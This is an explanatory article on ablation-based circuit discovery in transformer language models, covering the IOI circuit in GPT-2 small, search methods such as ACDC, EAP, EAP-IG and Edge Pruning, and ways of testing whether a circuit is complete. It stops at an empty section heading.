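# Completeness of Ablation-Based Circuit Discovery in Transformers

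## Transformers as graphs, and what a circuit is

Circuit discovery is a way to find which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to turn trained networks back into algorithms a person can follow. A researcher picks something that a language model does reliably, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher then switches off parts of the model and keeps a small set, called a circuit, that still gets the answer right. A circuit is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the behaviour, but it can get the answer right without being complete.

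### The residual stream and the graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between token positions. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position so far to determine how much information to take from each, then combines their value vectors in those proportions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small conventional neural network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019 and the standard test model in this literature, has 12 layers, each with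 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

What makes circuits possible is the way these components connect. A component does not hand its output to the next one in line. It adds the output to a running sum at that token position, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers. If $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ the output of head $j$ in that layer and $m_i$ the output of its MLP block, then

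$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i .$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) expands this sum to show that the input to any component is the original token embedding plus the output of every earlier component. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 as one term among many, and the layers in between don't need to pass it on. Multiplying the earlier head's output matrix by the later head's input matrix gives a "virtual weight" that directly links the two.

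The model is a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks. An edge is the contribution of one component's output to another component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 156 heads and MLP blocks. Most of these edges exist because a head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each can draw on different sources. A head in the last layer has 144 possible sources (the embedding, 132 earlier heads and 11 MLP blocks), so it has 432 incoming edges.

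Although a component's inputs add together, the effects of removing them may not. Each component applies a layer norm to the residual stream before using it. This rescales the whole vector according to its size, so removing one term changes how strongly all the others count. The components are also nonlinear. Removing two edges can therefore do much more or much less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

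A circuit is a subset of this graph. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a set of nodes and edges that localises how the full network performs a task. Other work uses coarser or finer units, from whole heads to single neurons.

### Switching parts off

Ablating a unit means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task. A replacement is necessary because later components still require an input of the usual kind. Researchers have mostly used three types of replacement value.

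The simplest replacement value for an ablated unit is zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a unit's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing removes. Wang and colleagues instead used the unit's mean output over a reference set of prompts. A mean removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Averaging over ordinary Mary-and-John sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the clue the model needs, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, matched by template to keep the grammar the same.

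The third option is the value the same unit takes when the model runs on another prompt. The advantage is that the unit only takes values it would produce on some input. Some newer methods fit a constant by optimisation.

Using another prompt's values requires a pair of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour. The corrupted prompt resembles it but lacks the feature that determines the answer. For the Mary-and-John sentence, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its internal values, and inserts some of them into a run on the other. This can go in either direction:

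- Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. If the right answer disappears, the model needed those units to maintain the behaviour.
- Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. If the right answer comes back, those units were enough to restore it.

Noising and denoising can find different parts of the same circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to promote "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds every component, since corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding removes the answer. Denoising one unit at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover the answer because "Peace" is still corrupted,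 but restoring the neuron does because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

Testing a whole circuit is noising on a large scale. The model runs on the clean prompt, and every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. In Hanna and colleagues' notation, let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if not, let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ in the current run, and let $z'_u$ be its output on the corrupted prompt. The input to component $v$ is then

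$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u .$$

This test is the same as the clean run if the circuit contains every edge, and the same as the corrupted run if it contains none. Circuits usually contain a small fraction of the edges, so the test corrupts nearly everything in the model. If the model still shows the behaviour, the circuit is faithful.

These methods find only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" identifies components that distinguish the two people, but misses any component that registers that the answer should be a country, because the model uses it in both runs. Mueller and colleagues go further and say that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

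### Two yardsticks

Whether the behaviour "survives" is a matter of degree, and two measures are common.

The first is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. If two logits differ by $d$, the first token is $e^d$ times as probable as the second. Suppose "Mary" gets 14.0 and "John" 10.5. The difference is 3.5, and "Mary" is about 33 times as probable. To compare across tasks, researchers often rescale so that the corrupted run counts as 0 and the clean run as 1:

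$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean run scores 3.5, the corrupted run scores 0, and the run with only the circuit intact scores 2.8, the circuit has recovered 80% of the behaviour.

Logit differences suit transformers because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so each output adds to or subtracts from the difference directly (layer norm aside). Probabilities are much less suitable. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a logit difference does not change when something raises both names' logits equally. It can also rise misleadingly, when an ablation only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

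The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full distribution over next tokens, $P$ from the intact model and $Q$ from the circuit:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

It is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they part. Say the intact model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 2% and everything else together 48%, while the circuit gives 25%, 1% and 74%. "Mary" is 25 times as probable as "John" in both, so the logit difference is 3.2 both times and the circuit looks perfect. Treating "everything else" as one outcome, the KL divergence is

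$$0.50\ln 2 + 0.02\ln 2 + 0.48\ln\tfrac{0.48}{0.74} \approx 0.15 .$$

The circuit has lost something, perhaps the part that makes the model expect a name at all. The researcher has to judge whether that part belongs to the task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) chose KL divergence for their search algorithm. It penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction, so a circuit gains nothing by leaving out components that lower the right answer's score, but it also registers a good deal of variation nobody cares about.

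### The IOI circuit

The Mary-and-John sentence is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. The first clause introduces two names, the second repeats one of them as the giver, and the model should complete the sentence with the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 of them. The model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, and gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

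They then searched for the circuit by hand using path patching, a form of noising that changes what one head sends to chosen targets and leaves its other connections unchanged. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those, and so on towards the input. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

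| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find that following token, and so detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
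| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little until someone ablates the name movers |

Together, the heads carry out a short algorithm that lists the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass along the position of the first "John", and only secondarily the name itself. When Wang and colleagues varied the two signals separately, position had more than twice the effect on the logit difference. It is unclear why the model has negative name movers, which work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

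The table has no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left all of them running throughout. Ablating any one block did little harm, except for the first. Ablating the other eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads are thus a circuit for IOI given twelve working MLP blocks, not the whole mechanism.

GPT-2 small is a very old model, but researchers still use the IOI task. Mueller and colleagues also test it on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, and research teams were competing to find better IOI circuits as recently as late 2025, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that researchers picked tasks like IOI because they are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading idea of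 how hard an arbitrary behaviour would be to study.

### What a working circuit can leave out

With everything outside it ablated, Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit comes within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. They also tested a 13-head version with no backup or negative name movers and fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. It came within 0.1, closer than the 26-head circuit, even though it left out heads with a measurable effect on the answer. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour without including the whole mechanism.

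Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They removed the three name movers, the heads that write "Mary" to the output, from the intact model. On their prompts, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, because the backup heads compensated.

So a circuit may reproduce a behaviour and still omit part of what produces it, or part of what would produce it if conditions changed. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one of the field's main limits is that it is hard to tell whether an identified computation produces a behaviour alone or jointly with others.

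A prediction from an incomplete circuit can fail on inputs where the model relies on an omitted part, and if the circuit is deleted, the model may still produce the behaviour through other components. An audit that only checks whether the circuit is present can also miss damage elsewhere in the model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons, which they describe as the ones with the largest weights, and left all 26 IOI heads in place. An inspector checking for the known circuit would have found every head present, although the model's accuracy on the task had dropped from 94.8% to 17.7%.

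## How the search algorithms decide what to remove

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through a series of patching experiments. An automated search has to find a circuit for any behaviour a researcher can write prompts for, and it can't test every possible circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, each of which can be in or out, so the number of possible circuits has 9,781 digits.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the search as an optimisation problem. Of all circuits $C$ that omit at least a share $c$ of the full graph $G$, find the one whose predictions stay closest to the full model's:

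$$\arg\min_C\; \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,x')\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c .$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ is the corrupted one, and $D$ is usually the KL divergence. Nobody can solve this exactly for a language model, so the algorithms approximate it. ACDC removes edges one at a time and measures how much $D$ increases. Edge attribution patching and related methods estimate that increase from gradients. Mask methods train a value for every edge that determines whether to keep it. Each of these approximations can remove parts that the model uses.

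### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole graph as the current circuit $H$, and sort its nodes from output to input.
2. At the first node, take one incoming edge and give it its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
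4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

For an edge $e$, the rule in step 3 is to drop it if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau .$$

Working backwards from the output saves effort because once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output. Its incoming edges then fail the test too, and the algorithm removes the whole branch.

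The rule compares each removal with the current circuit, not with the full model. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the rule removes an edge that raises the divergence from 0.100 to 0.104, then measures the next increase from 0.104. No single removal can raise the divergence by more than $\tau$, but the rule doesn't limit the total increase. Five hundred removals that each add 0.004 would add 2.0 in total, which is a very large divergence.

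The best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with "18" or a higher number. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges also covered all five component types in the hand-made circuit. This is good evidence that ACDC adds few irrelevant edges, but weaker evidence that it finds all the relevant ones, because the comparison is with a circuit that people assembled. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones.

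ACDC is also slow, because every edge needs its own run of the model over all the prompts. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar and colleagues judged that ACDC could not handle more than a few hundred examples or models with billions of parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has since gone slightly beyond that limit, using ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

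ACDC uses a greedy rule that tests each edge only once, against the circuit as it stands at that point. More computing power would not fix the limitations of this rule. A hundred edges that each matter slightly can all fall below $\tau$ even though the model relies on them together. When two paths do the same job, the order of testing can determine which one remains.

### Estimating every edge at once

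Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those experiments with one calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output. They then do a backward pass from the clean run. This gives the gradient of a loss at each component's input, meaning how fast the loss would change if that input moved slightly in any direction. The loss $L$ can be the logit difference with its sign flipped. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

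$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L ,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$. In words, it is how far the corruption would push $v$'s input, multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to a push in that direction. All edges into $v$ share one gradient, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score the entire graph. The search keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

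EAP calculates the score as if the loss changed linearly between the clean and corrupted values, which it often doesn't. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2=0.27$), and EAP typically estimated an edge's importance at about twice its true value. Yet EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is possible because a ranking can put the main edges near the top even when the estimates behind it are inaccurate.

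The more serious errors are false zeros, where an edge that matters gets a score of 0. Suppose a unit's effect on the answer is $\min(1,x)$, so it rises with $x$ up to 1 and then stays flat. In the clean run $x$ is 2, and in the corrupted run it is 0. Ablating the edge that supplies $x$ therefore reduces the effect by 1. But the gradient at $x=2$ is 0, so the score is $(0-2)\times 0=0$. The search ranks the edge at the bottom and discards it.

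Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for tracing a prediction to input words. EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. In the example, the gradient is 1 from $x=0$ to $x=1$ and 0 from there to $x=2$. The average is 0.5, and $0.5\times 2=1$, the true cost. In practice the method takes a few steps. With the five that Hanna and colleagues use, $x$ is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimate is $0.4\times 2=0.8$. That is a little low, but the edge is no longer invisible. The full score is

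$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\Big),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the two prompts and $m$ is the number of steps.

Only the embeddings move in a straight line here. The values inside the network follow whatever curve the earlier layers produce, so although the estimate was exact in the example, it may not be for a real edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true patching effects than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on every task, and agreed better on roughly the top 50 edges, but were not consistently closer to the true values.

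That was enough to make a large difference on some tasks. On subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were useless until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had ranked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and it had kept many heads with no incoming edges, which receive only corrupted input. After Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty.

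EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. The divergence between the intact model and itself is 0, its lowest possible value, so on the clean prompt every gradient is 0 and EAP scores every edge at 0. EAP-IG avoids this by using gradients from blended prompts, which are not zero.

On IOI with logit difference as the loss, circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off after recovering about 60% of the model's behaviour, despite EAP-IG's better gradients. Circuits built from true patching effects soon passed 80%. EAP and EAP-IG also score each edge with all the other edges intact, so they can underrate edges that only matter in combination.

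### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and through later components, and the two effects can oppose each other. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 4 through a later head. Ablating it lowers the logit difference by 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total effect is $5-5=0$, an error of 100%, and the head drops out of the ranking.

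Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in attribution patching (AtP), which scores components in the same way that EAP scores edges. Their improved version, AtP\*, adds GradDrop, which computes the score once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives a score of 5, and blocking any other gives 0. Their formula divides the sum by 11, so the final score is 0.45. This is less than half the true value, but high enough to put the head on a list for proper testing.

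Some evidence suggests that cancellation causes real misses. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that AtP had badly underrated and GradDrop recovered. The direct effect was 5 times the total effect in one neuron and 12 times in another, so a large indirect effect must have offset most of it in both. At a ratio of 12, an error of under 10% in estimating the indirect effect is enough to hide the neuron. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its low score must have another cause.

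AtP\* also corrects for saturation in attention. A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token does not respond to a slight change in its query, but a large change may redirect its attention completely. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. In tests on attention nodes in Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement.

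Positive and negative effects can also cancel across prompts. An edge that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it matters on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging.

AtP* also includes a check for what its search has missed, which is unusual. After testing the top-ranked components by real patching, the method patches random subsets of the rest and uses the results to put a statistical bound on the size of any overlooked effect. This is useful when there are too many components to test them all, as in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. But the bound only covers effects in the intact model. A backup name mover has almost no effect there, so even a perfect estimate would rank it near the bottom.

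### Training a switch for each edge

A third approach learns the circuit by gradient descent. The model's weights stay fixed, and every unit gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted values. Training adjusts the masks so that the output stays close to the full model's while as many masks as possible fall to 0.

Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021 to find the parts of a network that hold linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to find circuits by training on KL divergence and replacing masked-out components with corrupted values instead of zeros. The method masks whole components, so a head that stays keeps all its connections.

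Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the masks on edges. Each component's input follows the formula for testing a finished circuit, except that the switch $i_e$ on an edge can now stand anywhere between 0 and 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\text{KL}}(p_G\,\|\,p_C)+\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the share of edges currently switched off and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also change during training, so as to keep up the pressure while $s$ is short of the target.

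A circuit must either include an edge or leave it out, so each mask should end at 0 or 1. Edge Pruning draws each mask at random from a distribution that runs from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Many masks therefore land on exactly 0 or 1, and gradient descent can still adjust the distribution. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 determines which edges stay.

Edge Pruning trains all the masks together, so the value of one edge depends on which others remain, an advantage over scoring edges separately. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, it found circuits that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, where it found a circuit that matched the full model on a logic task with less than 0.04% of the edges, or about 1,550.

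Edge Pruning needs more time and memory because each component reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store all of them separately instead of as one running sum. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that on GPT-2 small, EAP took 4 seconds and Edge Pruning took 49 minutes.

Mask training may also build a circuit that the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues ran their search methods on "reset" networks, control models without the trained ability. Every method did better on the trained network, but subnetwork probing, which trains a mask, also made progress on the controls, mostly when it replaced components with zeros. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that subnetwork probing is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

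### Components that push against the right answer

GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the correct answer, "Mary". If ACDC uses logit difference as its metric, it drops any edge whose removal doesn't worsen the metric by at least $\tau$. Removing a negative name mover improves the metric, so ACDC drops it. Conmy and colleagues recovered none of these heads with logit difference. Using KL divergence instead should keep them in the circuit, but even then ACDC kept them only at very small thresholds.

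Omitting a part with the opposite effect can also hide another omission. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 and a circuit lacks only two heads, one that raises the score by 0.5 and one that lowers it by 0.5. If their effects are additive, the circuit also scores 3.5. Similar cancellation may explain why Wang and colleagues' 13-head circuit came closer to the full model's score than their 26-head one.

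Ranking edges by absolute score avoids the bias against opposing parts. Hanna and colleagues chose it for this reason, although they note that ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs the task better. On a task that involved naming a word's category, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit when even true patching scores did not, but they suspected that the circuit might be missing important heads with negative effects.

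*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces CD-T, a method that doesn't use gradients. It splits each activation into a part that comes from the component under study and a remainder, then calculates algebraically how both pass through the later layers. It runs in seconds. On three standard tasks, CD-T ranked heads from the hand-found circuit above other heads 97% of the time on average, which Hsu and colleagues credit to its recovery of negative and supporting heads. When a key from the part under study is multiplied by a query from the remainder, CD-T assigns the product to the remainder, so it could understate effects that need both.

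### Hybrids and the current ranking

Since EAP is fast and the other methods are more careful, several groups have combined them. Syed and colleagues found that running EAP first and ACDC on what was left worked better than EAP alone. Gu and colleagues used Edge Pruning as the second step instead, which cut the running time by 46% with nearly the same faithfulness. The combination also kept all four S-inhibition heads. EAP alone drops some of them when it has to produce a small circuit, because their individual scores are low. EAP has to keep plenty of edges in the first step, since any edge it removes can't return in the second. Gu and colleagues tested only IOI in GPT-2 small.

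In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid that risk by using EAP-IG scores only as starting values for the masks, so Edge Pruning can still bring back a low-scoring edge. They then average the result with the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends the two prompts at the input, as described above, and one that blends activations inside the network.

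The main public ranking is the leaderboard of MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. It tests circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph, and gives two scores. CMD measures how far the circuits' faithfulness lies from 1, so lower is better. CPR measures the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. These are the results that Arad and colleagues report for IOI:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
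|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble of Mondorf and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| EAP-IG with sign-based edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

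EAP-IG with blended inputs was the best of the original baselines on average, and Bayat Makou and colleagues still described it that way in June 2026. Among the 2025 entries, the hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR, averaging 1.83 over three combinations of model and task, against 1.59 for EAP-IG. Sign-based edge selection does best on CMD. However, no method is best for every model and task. Path scoring, which rates whole routes from input to output, is excellent on GPT-2 small but poor on Qwen, and sign-based selection does worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. Other work, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), changes the gradient step itself. That paper replaces the gradient in EAP and EAP-IG with a substitute called RelP and tests it on Llama 3.1.

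A high rank is weak evidence of completeness, and a high rank on CPR can even be evidence against it. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model does, most likely because they leave out parts that weaken the model's preference for that answer. The ensemble's CMD of 0.03 must come from different circuits, because it requires faithfulness close to 1. The entrants presumably ranked the same edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

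CMD is closer to what completeness requires, but it too can overlook missing components. The sign-based entry resamples the training prompts and filters out edges whose effect is positive in some samples and negative in others. Arad and colleagues suggest that this helps by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects, but the model still uses these components.

### What the objectives reward

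ACDC, the attribution methods and Edge Pruning search differently, but all of them look for a small circuit that reproduces the model's output. None of their objectives rewards including a part whose removal does no measurable harm. If either of two heads would be enough, keeping both makes the circuit larger but no more faithful, so the objective favours dropping one. Hanna and colleagues point out that many different circuits can be equally faithful, whereas one that is also complete should be relatively unique. They wanted to show that their circuits were complete but had no satisfactory test for it.

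DiscoGP is the exception. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, train masks over edges, and optionally over individual weights, and replace whatever is switched off with zeros. Their loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

The first is $-\sum_i\log p_C(\hat y_i\mid x_i)$, which is small when the circuit gives the full model's answer $\hat y_i$ a high probability. The sparsity term is the average strength of the masks. The completeness term depends on the complement $\bar C$, which is everything the circuit leaves out. It equals

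$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i,k}\ln\frac{1}{p_{\bar C}(y_k\mid x_i)},$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the possible answers. It is lowest when the complement gives all of them the same probability. With "Mary" and "John" as the two options, a complement split 50–50 contributes $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ per prompt, and one that still favours "Mary" by 90 to 10 contributes 1.20. Training can lower this term by moving the edges that still carry the answer into the circuit.

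On IOI, DiscoGP's edge-only circuit kept 3% of the edges and got every answer right, while its complement scored 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. When DiscoGP masked weights as well as edges, the complement scored 49.2%. The complement of an ACDC circuit of similar size also scored near chance, at 50.6%, but the ACDC circuit scored only 51.6% when zeros replaced the rest of the model. A complement at chance is therefore weak evidence of completeness unless the circuit also performs the task. The two methods' complements differed more on grammatical agreement, scoring 21.0% for edge-only DiscoGP and 54.6% for ACDC.

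Later work has reused this objective. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, keep its three terms and add a penalty for reusing edges from circuits already found. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the original three terms to transformers that process sound.

Even so, a circuit can satisfy the completeness term without being complete. Suppose two parallel paths each carry the answer, and both feed into the same final edge. A circuit made of one path and the final edge does the task. Its complement contains the second path but not the final edge, so it performs at chance. The circuit scores well on all three terms even though it omits the second path.

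## What completeness means and how it is measured

Wang and colleagues introduced completeness with the IOI circuit, requiring the circuit and the full model to keep matching when a researcher ablates the same components in both. Most recent work uses a less strict measure, much like the one in DiscoGP's loss, where a circuit is complete if the rest of the model can no longer do the task.

### The knockout definition

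Let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit $C$, and let $F(M)$ be the intact model's. Choose a set $K$ of units from the circuit and ablate them twice, once in the circuit and once in the full model. The incompleteness score for $K$ is

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big| ,$$

and the circuit is complete if this gap is small for every $K\subseteq C$. When $K$ is empty, the score is $|F(C)-F(M)|$, so a circuit has to be faithful to be complete.

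This can expose a redundant path that the circuit omits. In Wang and colleagues' example, either of two identical chains, $C_1$ and $C_2$, is enough for the task, but the circuit contains only $C_1$. If $K$ is all of $C_1$, removing it leaves the circuit empty, while the model can still do the task with $C_2$. The large gap in performance reveals the omission even if the researcher doesn't know that $C_2$ exists.

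The difficulty is the word "every". A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways:

- They drew ten sets uniformly at random.
- They took all the heads with one role, such as the three name movers.
- They built sets greedily to make the gap as large as possible. Each step drew ten random heads from the circuit and added one of them to $K$. (The pseudocode in their appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, which isn't quite the same as widening the gap.)

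They ran the same tests on the 13-head version of the circuit, which they called naive.

| | 26-head circuit | Naive 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap, $K$ empty | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random sets | Small gaps | Model scores much higher than circuit |
| Whole roles | Small gaps | Model scores much higher than circuit |
| Greedy sets | Gaps up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

Tests on random sets and whole roles show that the naive circuit is the less complete of the two, despite its smaller faithfulness gap. The greedy search found large gaps in both circuits. The largest it found, 3.09, is 87% of the intact model's logit difference, but the true maximum could be higher because the search may have missed larger gaps.

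It is less clear what the 26-head circuit lacks. One of the greedy sets consisted of two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous-token head (2.2). The other published sets also mix heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

A small gap can also be misleading if the knockout destroys the performance of both the model and the circuit. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied the knockout test to a 72-head circuit in Llama-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The circuit was as accurate as the full model. With the circuit's seven "position transmitter" heads ablated in both, the model still got 23% of answers right and the circuit only 2%, perhaps because the model has backup heads that the circuit lacks. Ablating the 20 "position detector" heads left the model at 4% and the circuit at 2%. Both scores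 are below the 14% expected from guessing, so their similarity is not evidence that the circuit is complete.

### The removal test

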